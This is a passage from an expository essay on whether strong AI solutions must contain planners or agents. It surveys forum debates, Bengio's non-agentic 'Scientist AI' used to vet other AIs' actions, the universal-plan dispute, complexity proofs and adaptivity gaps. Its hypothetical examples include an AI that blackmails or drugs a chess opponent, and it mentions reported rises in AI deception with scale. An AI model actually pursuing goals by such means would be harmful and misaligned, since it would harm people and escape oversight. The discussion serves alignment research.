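The replies mostly tried to supply the missing premise. DaemonicSigil, the commenter who had suggested difficulty and isolation from the real world, thought a safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis, because the problem is isolated, but probably couldn't start a billion-dollar company. When Ngo asked exactly which tasks a safe system couldn't do, DaemonicSigil conceded that nobody knows, but thought there must be some. An algorithm that is good at trading stocks might be enough to make a billion dollars. But if the company has to sell a real product against strong competitors,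 the system has to work out how to outwit them, and it would then be close to realizing that it could outwit people in general.

Another commenter, Garrett Baker, drew the line where people can no longer specify the goal. A chess program's world contains only board positions, so programmers can define winning exactly. A general system asked to win at chess also knows about the opponent, the building and the power supply, so the goal of winning no longer rules out drugging the opponent. Baker allowed that a specialized system might find a solution to cancer in a similarly small world. Otherwise, he thought, people would need to check a plan's effects before carrying it out. Whether people can specify the goal is a more useful test than difficulty alone, because someone can apply it to a particular task.

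Ngo replied to the example of the grandmaster's trip to Madrid that a more agentic system would do better but isn't necessary for doing very well. He told another commenter that what matters is what *some* AI that people can build could do safely. Suppose an ordinary chess program beats the grandmaster in 99% of games, and a program that also blackmails him wins 99.9%. If "close to the maximum" means within half a percentage point, every solution that qualifies includes blackmail. If it means within one point, the ordinary program qualifies, and a developer who stops training at 99% never pushes the system toward blackmail. So the strong form of the claim can be true of the last fraction of a percent and still matter very little to someone who doesn't need that last fraction.

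The record up to 2021 gave Ngo some support. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss "grand challenges", including chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding, that AI had met with systems far less general than people had expected. Ngo expected this to continue through theorem-proving, programming and many types of scientific research. Yudkowsky was comfortable with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis without disaster, but he put designing tiny machines that protein-built factories could make in a different class. Every success on Ngo's list has either fixed rules or a well-defined answer that people can check, so the list is weak evidence about tasks that have neither.

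### The price of searching

Ngo's argument leaves room for search, and chess programs do plenty of it. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* questions whether training favors even that much. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that training prefers short programs and that a search is a short way to encode a complicated policy. The post replies that a program's length ignores how long it takes to run. Bogosort, probably the shortest program for sorting a list, shuffles the list at random until the items happen to be in order, which for 20 items takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ shuffles on average.

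Programmers like short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. With neural networks, engineers fix the size of the computation first, and training then adjusts the settings to work as well as possible within it. For example, a network might run 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiply-and-add operations in each, or 5 billion in total. If it takes 500 million operations to evaluate one candidate properly, the network can compare at most ten candidates, which is about 3 bits of search, and this leaves no computation for anything else. Using the same operations to apply well-tuned rules might give much better answers.

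The post limits this conclusion in several ways. It covers only search in the narrow sense, so training could still produce controllers that represent a goal and work toward it. Search might also win in environments with few patterns to exploit, such as random mazes. Evolution had to fit its designs into a small genome, which favored compact methods. Networks have more room in their parameters, but future training methods might impose a similar constraint. The calculation also assumes a single pass through the network. A system that runs the network thousands of times on one problem, reading its own notes in between, can use thousands of times as much computation.

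One commenter expected training to produce a small, efficient search guided by learned rules of thumb. The author agreed that networks may already do this, but wouldn't call the result very search-like, since most of the work would go into choosing where the search starts. Another commenter argued that simple behaviors take up more of the space of possible networks, so training is more likely to find them. The author replied that behaviors that are simple in this sense don't have to be short to describe.

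A third commenter asked for an example of an algorithm as capable as a human that does no search. The author offered AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, which he described as superhuman and very unlikely to compare many possibilities before each move. That is a guess about the network's internal workings that only an experiment could settle. Even if the guess is right, AlphaStar still works toward winning a long game by reacting to its opponent, which makes it a strong controller. The objection about compute therefore applies to step 2 and gives no assurance about step 4.

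The author also speculates about AI systems that only write code. Programmers prefer explicit searches with simple objectives, and a system that learns to write code from them might pick up the same preference. Such a "tool" could therefore produce more brittle optimizers than a network trained directly on the task.

### A scientist that does not act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It is designed to give strong scientific help without having goals in the world. Its world model produces theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Researchers would train it to explain observations accurately, and would not reward it for what happens in the world after it answers.

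Bengio and his colleagues say that the training objective has a single best solution, the correct probability of each answer given the data, so more computing power should bring the system closer to honest predictions. They cite evidence that current AI systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. They also argue that probabilistic predictions are enough to design good experiments, so science doesn't need an agent trained by trial and error. People could use the system to speed up research, or to estimate the risk that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

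A prediction can also change what it predicts, as when a forecast affects an election. The team would therefore ask the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. They acknowledge that someone could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach a goal, doing that and reporting the result. This is the fourth kind of output on Soares's list, a program that asks for observations and returns only the next action. Bengio proposes adding safeguards, including security around the system and laws about its use.

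In his account, the leading AI companies are increasingly building general-purpose agents instead. This is some evidence against Drexler's view that such agents offer no compelling value, since the companies evidently expect customers for them. But it doesn't show that a set of services would do the work any worse.

In a comment on the paper's announcement, one reader said the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. He could train a program that classifies chess moves by quality, and it would be an agent only because someone calls its outputs "moves". Yudkowsky had made a similar point to Ngo in 2021. An AI that only produces plans becomes an agent when someone adds a switch that sends its outputs to a motor, so he thought it could hardly be very different from an agent inside.

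A defender of the proposal replied that how people train a system matters more than what they call it. At one extreme, a system trained for years on a company's stock price, taking many actions a second and seeing the results, is almost certain to become a powerful agent if it becomes competent at all. At the other, a system whose training score depends only on its answers is much less likely to become one. The defender also denied that a system becomes an agent whenever people act on its advice. A powerful agent is worrying because it adjusts its outputs to how people will respond, in order to bring about a particular result. An oracle that answers only according to what is true gives a council the same flood forecast whether the council will panic or ignore it.

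The defender and the critic both thought that connecting an oracle to the world in a feedback loop could produce dangerous agency. The defender found asking for a plan much less worrying. The critic thought it was plausibly less worrying, but doubted that people could easily avoid building an agent by accident. Another commenter argued that if agency helps with curing cancer, a less agentic system might need much more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra power might bring some agency back. He suspected that this tradeoff might depend on which ability people need, and that finding out might take experiments.

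The exchange ended without settling whether an oracle trained only for truth could still push the world toward a goal when people use its answers in the obvious way, for instance by asking it for a robot's code and installing whatever it gives them. It could, depending on what they ask. "What is the chance that this drug shrinks this tumor?" has a harmless true answer. But the true answer to "Which plan is most likely to cure cancer?" is the plan at the top of Wentworth's list, and if that plan includes an AI agent, an honest system with no goals will recommend building one.

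## Whether every contingency can be written down in advance

Soares argues that a full plan for a hard project would be too large to produce in advance. His argument depends on how small such a plan can be made. AI researchers had much the same dispute in 1989 over robots that stacked toy blocks.

### Universal plans

A classical planning program finds a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to the goal, and a robot then carries it out. In 1987 the computer scientist Marcel Schoppers gave an example where this works badly, in which a robot stacks blocks while a baby wanders around, sometimes knocking them down or moving them. Once the baby moves a block, the rest of the planned actions may be useless.

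Schoppers proposed a "universal plan" instead, which gives an action for every situation the robot could be in. The robot looks at the blocks, finds the matching entry, carries out the action and looks again. If the baby undoes some of the work, the new situation also has an entry. Schoppers's dissertation, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), explains how a program can build such a plan from descriptions of what each action does.

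The best-known criticism came from Matthew Ginsberg, then at Stanford. His *Universal Planning* (1989) defines a universal plan as any function from possible situations to "primitive" actions, which the robot can carry out immediately. Without the word "primitive", the plan's response to every situation could be "think about the situation and decide what to do", which describes an ordinary planner. A universal plan is therefore a fixed rule that reacts to its inputs, which is step 1 on the scale, and all the planning happens before the robot starts.

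Universal plans can be much smaller than the tree Soares describes, because the tree needs an entry for every history and a universal plan needs one only for every situation. Take the project with 20 experiments and ten possible results for each. Suppose the right next step depends only on how often each result has come up so far, not on the order. Before the last experiment there are 10¹⁹ possible histories, but only 28!/(9! × 19!) ≈ 6.9 million different tallies, and a phone could store an entry for each. If the order does matter, this saving disappears.

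### Ginsberg's count

Ginsberg considers only how much space a universal plan takes up, not how long it takes to work out. He measures its size by the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes it, rather than assuming it is stored as a plain table, since a clever encoding might be much shorter.

Suppose the robot has n sensors that each read yes or no, and a possible actions, each with a wire that switches it on. Ginsberg assumes that every combination of readings can occur and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. There are then 2ⁿ situations, and in each of them the plan picks one of 2ᵃ on-off settings for the action wires. The number of different universal plans is

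(2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ)

Next he counts circuits. A gate with two inputs has four input combinations and can be on or off for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 types of gate. A circuit of g gates has 2g gate inputs and a action wires to connect, and each of these can connect to any of the g gates or n sensors. The number of circuits with g gates is therefore at most

16ᵍ (g + n)^(2g + a)

If there are more plans than circuits of a given size, some plans need a bigger circuit. In the simplest case, a = 1, the circuit only decides whether to act. Setting the two counts equal, taking logarithms and dropping one small term gives

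g(4 + 2 log₂(g + n)) = 2ⁿ

Solving this for different numbers of sensors shows how fast the circuits grow:

| Yes/no sensors | Situations | Gates for a typical plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 60 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 31,000 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | about 20 million |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | about 15 billion |
| 60 | about 10¹⁸ | about 10¹⁶ |

Almost all plans are about this large. With 20 sensors, circuits of up to 28,000 gates can produce fewer than one in 2^100,000 of the possible plans.

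Ginsberg uses the case a = 1 to argue that a slightly inaccurate plan, such as one that has a robot move a block 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, wouldn't be much smaller. Even if all the actions are merged into one and the circuit decides only whether to act, it still needs exponentially many gates. Allowing mistakes in a few situations doesn't help much either. If a circuit may be wrong in 1% of situations, a typical plan still takes, by the count, about 92% as many bits to describe.

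### Do real tasks have typical plans?

The count covers arbitrary functions, and a robot's task might be one of the rare functions with a short description. Ginsberg accepts this and says Schoppers has to show that the tasks robots will face are of this kind. He is pessimistic that they are, and gives three examples.

A universal plan specifies an action for every possible situation. If a robot has to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake", there are more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and the plan needs an action for each. In chess, a human player who attacks a queen can assume that the opponent will move it, but a universal plan also has to cover every bad reply. Moving one piece by one square can also change which move is best, so the plan can't simply give the same move for similar positions.

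The third example uses the baby from Schoppers's own scenario. If the baby keeps moving the first block while the robot fetches the second, a person would soon try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. Which of these is sensible depends on where the baby is and whose baby it is. Ginsberg concludes that even here the right action depends on many sensor readings in subtle ways.

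David Chapman, then a graduate student at MIT, replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that nothing in the count is specific to choosing actions, so it would equally show that vision is impossible. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹²⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of 20 by 20 pixels, yet small programs can recognize handwritten digits in pictures of that size. Vision is feasible because most of the possible pictures never occur, and the rest fall into groups that a program can treat alike. Chapman expected the same to be true of action.

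He then wrote a program, Blockhead, that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It copies any stack of lettered blocks, and he showed it working with 45 blocks, which have 45! ≈ 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Its decision-making part is a circuit of 152 gates, and it acts correctly in every arrangement.

Blockhead's circuit sees the blocks only through a handful of markers that it can move around an image. To copy a stack, it:

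1. finds the bottom block of the stack and puts a marker on it;
2. finds another block with the same letter;
3. moves anything on top of that block to the table, one block at a time;
4. puts the block on the new stack;
5. moves the first marker up one block and repeats, until the marker is over empty space.

Blockhead avoids the exponential growth in two ways. It uses the structure of the task to ignore whatever doesn't affect the next move. For example, it doesn't matter which blocks are piled on the one it needs, because they all go on the table. It also has memory, since the positions of the markers record how much it has copied. A universal plan in Ginsberg's sense has no memory and has to work everything out again from the current readings.

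Blockhead depends heavily on its markers, though. One operation Chapman provides finds a block with a given letter, and his program's visual system reads the letter directly from the data describing the blocks rather than from an image. Ginsberg had already complained that Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, solved the fruitcake problem only by adding sensors designed for it. Chapman replies that his operations, apart from reading letters, are general and compatible with what neuroscientists know about human vision. Still, Blockhead shows that 152 gates are enough *given* a visual system that picks out the right features, and finding those features may be most of the difficulty in a new problem.

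Stacking blocks is also easy if a few extra moves are acceptable. A robot can put every block on the table and then build the tower, moving each block at most twice. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) shows that finding the shortest sequence of moves is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. So a very small fixed rule gets a good result in this domain, and only the best result is hard to get.

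### Plans as stored answers

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends universal plans as caches, or stores of answers computed earlier, with each answer covering a whole class of situations. A robot with such a plan uses more memory but spends less time choosing its next action. Schoppers thought that Ginsberg went too far toward saving memory and that the opposite extreme was also undesirable.

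Five years later, Schoppers (1994) argued in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* that the count doesn't estimate the size of real plans because it assumes that sensors are independent. In practice, if block A is on block B, then B is not on A and nothing else is directly on B, so many combinations of readings can't happen. He counted only the w combinations that can happen and found that the average plan's size should grow in proportion to w/log w.

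A universal plan specifies an action for every possible situation. Universal plans for stacking N blocks grow only in proportion to N³, although there are about Nᴺ arrangements. For nine blocks, N³ is 729 and Nᴺ is about 387 million. Schoppers attributes the difference to the plans' use of variables. A rule such as "if something is on top of the block you need, move it to the table" covers every block, while a circuit without variables needs a version for each pair of blocks.

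His general estimate for plans with variables is (w/log w) raised to the power

1/logₚ(p + (b − 1)v)

where p is the number of conditions each action requires, v is how many of those conditions introduce a new variable, and b is how many things each variable could stand for. If p = 3, v = 1 and b = 10, the power is about 0.44. With a trillion possible situations, an average plan without variables would have a size of around 25 billion, and one with variables around 40,000, ignoring constant factors. Without any variables (v = 0), the power is 1 and the saving disappears.

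This reply is strong when situations involve many interchangeable objects, as with blocks. It helps much less when the objects differ in ways that matter, such as whose baby is in the room. Cancer research probably has some of both, since a standard trial protocol covers thousands of patients with one set of rules, while an unexpected finding about one protein may need a response that wouldn't work in any other case.

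### Putting "plan" in the table

Ginsberg's position was more moderate than his opponents sometimes made it sound. He says he would not argue against planning for all the reasonably likely contingencies, or even the "vaguely likely" ones. He objects only to planning for every contingency. Someone who prepares only for the likely ones must either plan again when something unexpected happens or accept that the robot will never handle situations its designers didn't prepare for.

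Nilsson had suggested letting one of the actions in the table be "plan". In most situations the robot finds a ready-made action in the table, and in the rest it runs a planning program. Ginsberg agrees that this solves the problem, but only because it gives the robot a planner again. The table is then just a way of storing plans the robot already has. He also doubts that better storage would help much, because most of the computation is likely to go into working out what to do when there is no stored plan. Schoppers had found that organizing the plans as a decision tree cut the time to find the right one by about 30%.

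Suppose the flood council gives its gate operators a table for ordinary days and a program that compares gate schedules when the readings match no row. If the table covers 99% of days, the program runs on about four days a year. But those may well be the days when the town could flood, so the program may account for most of the solution's effect on V(s). The solution as a whole is at step 2, like the program on its own.

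The two sides ended up closer than their titles suggest. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989), he says that all three seem to accept a distinction between pure reactive plans, which specify an action in every situation, and caching plans, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Chapman agreed that many tasks need plans. He thought that people's plans can be short because their users are intelligent and can be relied on to act sensibly, so a plan only has to specify what to do where that isn't obvious. This is close to Soares's view that reasoners compress plans, although Chapman had set out to show how much a system could do without planning.

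### Small, fast and correct

Peter Jonsson and Christer Bäckström thought that neither side had settled the matter rigorously. Ginsberg's count shows that most plans are large, but the plans people want might all be exceptions. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Bäckström, 1996) describes a kind of planning problem for which a good universal plan almost certainly can't be small.

They ask for a universal plan with three properties:

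- It is small. Its size, together with any memory it uses, grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.
- It is fast. The time it takes to choose each action is limited in the same way.
- It is weakly complete. From any situation where the goal is reachable, following the plan gets there eventually, though not necessarily by the shortest route.

They prove that no universal plan can have all three properties for every planning problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes of problems that starts with P (problems a computer can solve quickly) and NP (problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly). Most computer scientists believe that each class contains problems that the earlier ones don't. A collapse would mean that the classes stop growing at some point. Nobody has ruled this out, but it would be very surprising.

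The proof turns a universal plan into a machine for solving logic puzzles:

1. In a puzzle called 3SAT, there are n variables that can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The question is whether some choice of values meets every condition. A fast method for 3SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP.
2. For each n, Jonsson and Bäckström set up a planning problem. The available actions are to give a variable a value, which can't change afterwards, and to tick off a condition that some variable already meets. The goal is to have all 8n³ possible conditions ticked.
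3. To encode a particular puzzle, they start with every condition that is *not* in the puzzle already ticked. The goal is then reachable exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and never takes more than 8n³ + 2n actions.
4. The actions and the goal depend only on n, so one universal plan has to work for every puzzle with n variables. Anyone with a small, fast plan could solve any such puzzle quickly by following the plan and seeing whether it reaches the goal.
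5. Such a plan would be a short crib sheet for all the puzzles of one size. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had proved in 1980 that if short crib sheets like this existed for every size, the hierarchy would collapse.

Step 5 works however the crib sheet is obtained, even if no computer could ever produce it. So the theorem also applies to an oracle with unlimited intelligence, since it rules out the existence of the plan and not just the ability to find it. The proof also uses only very simple actions, which need at most two conditions to hold and never undo anything.

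Removing either limit makes the problem easy. Without the limit on size, a universal plan can be a decision tree that checks one fact after another and ends at the right action. The tree is fast but exponentially large. Without the limit on time, the plan can be a short planning program that finds a shortest route to the goal in each situation, outputs only the first action, and starts from scratch in the next situation. It has to find a *shortest* route, because otherwise it might switch the same thing on and off forever. On the scale, the decision tree is at step 1 and the planner is at step 2.

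This partly supports Soares, because for some problems a small solution that always works must do a lot of computing at run time. But the theorem's definition of a universal plan covers any small, fast program that picks actions, including a planner. The theorem therefore rules out small, fast planners for these problems as well as short tables, and a superhuman agent would face the same limit. Ginsberg had noticed a similar difficulty with his own count. A computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, and he admits that his only reason for expecting planners to do better is that people solve problems by "figuring out what to do".

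The theorem is also about the worst case. It doesn't rule out a small, fast plan that reaches the goal from 99% of the starting points, which might be enough for a flood council. And it requires a plan to find only some route to the goal, whereas the strong form of the claim is about scores close to the maximum. Jonsson and Bäckström report a 1994 result about the best routes by Bart Selman, another computer scientist. Even for stacking blocks, where a system like Blockhead can always build the tower, some goals have no small, fast universal plan that always takes the fewest moves, again assuming that those short crib sheets don't exist.

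### Random moves and repeated patterns

Jonsson and Bäckström later looked for ways around their own theorem. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000), they and Patrik Haslum let universal plans make random choices and considered only problems where the robot can undo every move. They showed that, for these problems, a plan that moves at random until it reaches the goal is small, chooses each move quickly, and can be made to reach the goal with any probability below 1.

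A random walk can take a very large number of moves. Ten yes/no facts give only 1,024 situations, but the general guarantee for a 90% chance of success allows up to about 5.4 billion moves. That bound is pessimistic, and the paper gives tighter ones, but some of these problems have no short solution. A random walk also does no planning, and its trial and error happens in the world rather than in a computer. That may be fine for toy blocks, but it is no use for managing a reservoir, where some mistakes are permanent.

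Bäckström and Jonsson (2012), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, ask whether every very long plan has a short description. They give the example of a counter made of switches. A switch can be turned on only when all the lower ones are on, and turning it on turns those off. Counting until 40 switches are all on takes 2⁴⁰ − 1 moves, about a trillion, but the instructions fit in 40 lines. Counting with k switches means counting with k − 1, flipping switch k, and counting with k − 1 again. The instructions are short because the plan repeats itself, and they contain no reasoner.

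Other researchers had shown that plans for several classes of problem always have short descriptions like this. Bäckström and Jonsson show that it is unlikely that every plan has a short description, of any form, that lets someone read off the next action quickly. So reasoners are one way to compress a plan, as Soares says, but not the only way.

### Does acting like an agent mean being one?

These results all concern the size of a plan. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), asked more broadly whether a system that behaves like an agent has to be built like one.

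A giant lookup table that lists what an agent would do after every possible history would behave exactly like the agent without any planning inside it, so it seems that a solution needn't contain an optimizer. Garrabrant conjectures that if a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like structure in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. He doesn't count the table as a counterexample, because filling it in might require an agent. A program that prints every possible table isn't a counterexample either, because someone still has to pick out the right one. He would like "agent-like" to be broad enough to include evolution. That would cover an example from the discussion, the Sphex wasp, which always responds to the same stimulus in the same way.

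This is weaker than the claim about solutions. A table that a planner filled in last year satisfies the conjecture, even though the table, like the bottle cap, was produced by an optimizer but does not contain one.

John Wentworth offered a bounty for progress on the question. In a discussion of his post *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), he says that a disproof would have to show that nothing basically like the claim is true, since a counterexample that works only under very specific conditions might just mean that the claim was badly stated. A physical counterexample would be more convincing than a mathematical one, because it wouldn't depend on the details of a definition.

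Alex Altair made the question more precise in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). He imagines running every possible policy in a wide range of environments and keeping only those that score well and have a short description. The length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables. If each observation is a single yes or no, a table covering 40 steps needs about 2 trillion rows. Adding new environments can also exclude tables, since a table has no rows for situations its author left out. The range of environments has to be wide because simple ones have simple solutions, such as keeping to the left-hand wall, which works in any maze without loops.

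Altair guesses that an agent has three parts: a model of the world, a planning part that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of what it values. He would like to prove that the policies left after the filtering have more of this structure the longer they run, the higher they score and the shorter they are. He says that this is not yet even a conjecture, because he hasn't defined most of the terms, and that a disproof would be just as exciting. *Agent structure problem*, a wiki page by his research group, calls the idea "pre-formal".

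Researchers have made more progress on the first of the three parts. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can pursue many goals over several steps and whose success rate never falls too far below the best possible. The paper proves that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can reconstruct an accurate model of its environment. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether a sluice gate will jam at most three times in 100 openings or more often than that. A competent agent's choice shows whether the jam rate is above or below roughly 3%, and watching it bet on enough other thresholds lets us estimate the rate closely.

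The original proof assumed that the agent can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes that assumption and shows that even less general agents contain enough information for a world model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent must have memory and an internal state that supports prediction if it does well *on average* across a structured family of prediction tasks. The structure an agent needs depends on the tasks it has to do.

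These theorems show that a system can't be good at many different tasks in an environment without somehow encoding how that environment works, which makes a general solution built from a few simple rules less plausible. They don't show that the system has a planning part or represents any values, and they don't distinguish planners from lookup tables. The 2025 proof uses only the agent's choices, so a giant lookup table that made the same choices would "contain" the same world model.

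People also disagree about which of these descriptions fits existing AI systems. A March 2026 post, *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, prompted a debate about how much a language model can remember from one step to the next. One commenter objected to counting only the word fragment that the model outputs at each step, which carries about 10 bits, because later steps can also read the model's earlier internal states, which hold far more. The amount of memory matters because a system with very little could hardly carry out a long plan that it had made internally.

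Settling the general question would require proving that short policies that do well across varied environments must contain a planning part, or building one that doesn't. For a particular problem, someone could list the situations likely to come up and check how many different responses they need, as Schoppers did for blocks. If a few thousand rules cover nearly all of them, people can write the solution down in advance, but if the best response keeps changing with small details, as it does in chess, they will need something that works it out at run time. The answer also depends on how much a plan loses in the situations it doesn't cover, which none of these size results measures.

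## How much is gained by reacting to results

Suppose an engineer knows that one of the 1,024 sections of a buried pipe is leaking. She can test the pressure at any joint to learn which side of it the leak is on. If she sees each result before choosing the next joint, she can find the leaking section in 10 tests by testing the middle of the pipe, then the middle of the leaking half, and so on. If she has to choose all her tests beforehand, she has to test all 1,023 joints, because if she skips one, she can't tell which of the two sections beside it is leaking.

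Seeing the results early would gain her nothing if she had equipment that could seal off any set of sections and check whether the leak was among them. She could number the sections from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary and, for each digit, test together all the sections that have a 1 in that place. The ten results would give her the number of the leaking section, and she could order all ten tests in advance.

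We can also compare the two ways of working by score, which here is the engineer's chance of digging up the right section after ten tests. If she tests joints and reacts to the results, she always finds it. If she picks the ten joints beforehand, they cut the pipe into 11 stretches, and she has to guess within one of them. Her chance is then 11/1,024, or about 1%, so reacting makes her about 93 times as likely to succeed. If she can seal off sets of sections, she always succeeds whether or not she reacts to the results, so the ratio is 1.

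Computer scientists define the adaptivity gap as the expected score of the best policy that reacts to results, divided by the expected score of the best plan fixed in advance. The gap for a class of problems is the largest ratio for any problem in the class. The definition ignores how hard it is to find or store the policy or the plan. A universal plan counts as reacting here, even though it is written beforehand, because its actions depend on what happens.

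### Problems where the gain is limited

Brian Dean, Michel Goemans and Jan Vondrák introduced the adaptivity gap in 2004 for the stochastic knapsack problem. Each item has a known value and an uncertain size, and the packer learns an item's size only by putting it in the bag. The aim is to pack as much value as possible before the bag is full.

The "bag" can also be a working day. Suppose a repair crew has ten hours before a flood arrives and three jobs it could do:

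| Job | Value | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 2 or 6, equally likely |
| B | 2 points | 8 |
| C | 1 point | 4 |

No fixed order averages more than 3 points. For example, doing A and then B earns 2 points for A, plus 2 more in the half of cases where A is quick. A crew that reacts starts with A, then does B if A took two hours and C if it took six. It averages 2 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 3.5 points, about 1.17 times as many as the best fixed order.

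Dean, Goemans and Vondrák proved that the gap for the whole class is at most 4, so some fixed order always earns at least a quarter of what the best reacting policy earns. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) showed in *Stochastic Knapsack* that this gap is at least 1.37. They mainly study a harsher version in which exceeding the capacity loses everything, like a drone that crashes with all its samples if its battery runs out. In that version, the gap is between 2 and 8.47.

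They also asked how much a policy gains by checking the results once. In the harsher version, a policy that checks the remaining capacity once earns at most 1 + ln 2 ≈ 1.69 times as much as the best fixed plan, and some problems reach that limit. For some problems, a policy with full feedback still earns at least 1.18 times as much as the best policy that checks once. With the leaking pipe, the engineer could test every 32nd joint and then test the 31 joints inside the leaking stretch. That takes 62 tests in two batches instead of 1,023 in one.

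Another well-studied class of problems has diminishing returns, or is "submodular", meaning that each extra success adds less the more successes there already are. Suppose a laboratory wants a compound that blocks each of 20 proteins and can afford 400 tests. Each compound has a 1 in 20 chance of blocking the protein it is tested on, and a second blocker for the same protein adds nothing. The best fixed plan spends 20 tests on each protein and finds a blocker for 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of them on average, or about 12.8. A laboratory that moves on to the next protein as soon as it finds a blocker averages about 18.3, or 1.43 times as many.

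This is a small case of an example in *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing* (2016). As the numbers grow, the ratio approaches e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, 2009) proved that the ratio can't go higher when returns diminish and the limit on choices is a matroid, a type that includes "at most 400 tests" and "at most 20 tests of each kind". *Submodular Dominance and Applications* (2022) extends this bound to some other kinds of limit.

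Reacting to results can help more when the rules restrict which tests can follow which, as when a geologist on foot can test only the ground along her route. Problems in which someone checks items to find out which are good are called stochastic probing. *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* (2019) proves that, for problems with diminishing returns, reacting to results does at most twice as well on average as the best fixed plan, and that this limit is exact, provided that any permitted sequence of tests can be stopped early.

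With more complicated rules, the gap can grow without limit. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) considers problems with one set of rules for which of n items can be tested and another for which can be kept. The only requirement is that any part of a permitted set is also permitted. The gap can then grow at least in proportion to (log n/log log n)². This growth is slow, since going from a million items to a trillion multiplies that expression by only about 2.5.

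### Paying before you know

The gap can become very large, even with simple rules, when each attempt costs money. In a problem called Pandora's box, which the economist Martin Weitzman analyzed in 1979, a player pays to open boxes and keeps only the best prize found. Suppose each box costs £9 to open and has a 1 in 10 chance of containing £100. On average, a player who opens boxes until a prize turns up pays for ten and makes £10. A player who must pay for a set number in advance makes an average of £1 with one or two boxes and 10p with three, and loses money on average with more.

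The gap here is 10, and it grows as the profit margin shrinks. Suppose a box costs 99p and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing £1,000. The player who can stop still makes £10 on average. A player who has to choose the number of boxes in advance does best with eleven and makes less than 6p on average, so the gap is about 180.

*Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) adds costs of this kind to the stochastic knapsack. In its example, the head of a research group has a list of tasks to finish by the end of the day. Each task takes effort whether or not it is finished in time, and nobody knows how long it will take. The paper measures how thin the margins are with a number α, roughly the largest ratio of a task's cost to its net gain if it succeeds. A task that costs £99 and pays £100 has a ratio of 99.

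They then compared several policies that all follow a fixed order of tasks but react to different degrees:

| Policy | How it reacts to the time left | How far it can fall behind the best reacting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Not at all | In proportion to α |
| Fixed order, may stop | Stops when going on isn't worth the cost | In proportion to √α |
| Fixed order, may skip | Also skips any task whose threshold is above the time left | A constant factor, whatever α is |

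So even when the margins are extremely thin, a list of tasks with one number next to each is enough to stay within a constant factor of the best possible policy. An algorithm can compute the list and the numbers beforehand. Someone following the list only has to look at the clock, so the solution is at step 1 on the scale. But a constant factor can still be a big loss, so this doesn't refute the strong form of the claim.

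These results assume that whoever designs the policy knows the probabilities involved. Barak and colleagues show that a designer who knows only a few summary statistics for each task, such as the average time and the spread, can do worse than a fully informed one by a factor proportional to α, even if the policy reacts to everything that happens.

### Reacting by formula

Even when the adaptivity gap is large, the best policy may not involve any search. In some problems, a formula that someone can work out once gives the best reaction to results. The standard example comes from control engineering.

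Suppose the flood council wants to keep a reservoir at a target level. This morning the water is x centimeters above the target, and the council uses the gates to change the level by u. Overnight the weather changes it by a further w, which is unpredictable and averages zero. Tomorrow the water will be x + u + w centimeters above the target. Each day's penalty is x² for being off target plus u² for moving water, and the council wants to keep the long-run penalty low.

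Suppose that the future cost of starting a day at x is Px² plus a constant, for some number P. The council then chooses u to minimize

x² + u² + P(x + u)²

where the effect of the weather is another constant and makes no difference to the choice. The best u is −Px/(1 + P). Putting this back into the formula gives P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or P² = P + 1, so P ≈ 1.618 and

u ≈ −0.618x

The council should correct about 62% of the error every morning. Engineers call this linear-quadratic control, and similar formulas work for systems with many levels and gates.

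The adaptivity gap is very large here. If the weather typically moves the level by 1 centimeter a day, the formula's penalty averages about 1.6 a day, however long the council uses it. The best fixed schedule is to leave the gates alone, because the weather is as likely to raise the level as to lower it. But the errors then build up, and the average daily penalty is about 50 over 100 days and about 500 over 1,000 days. So the council needs something that reacts to the level, but no planner could do better than a single multiplication each morning.

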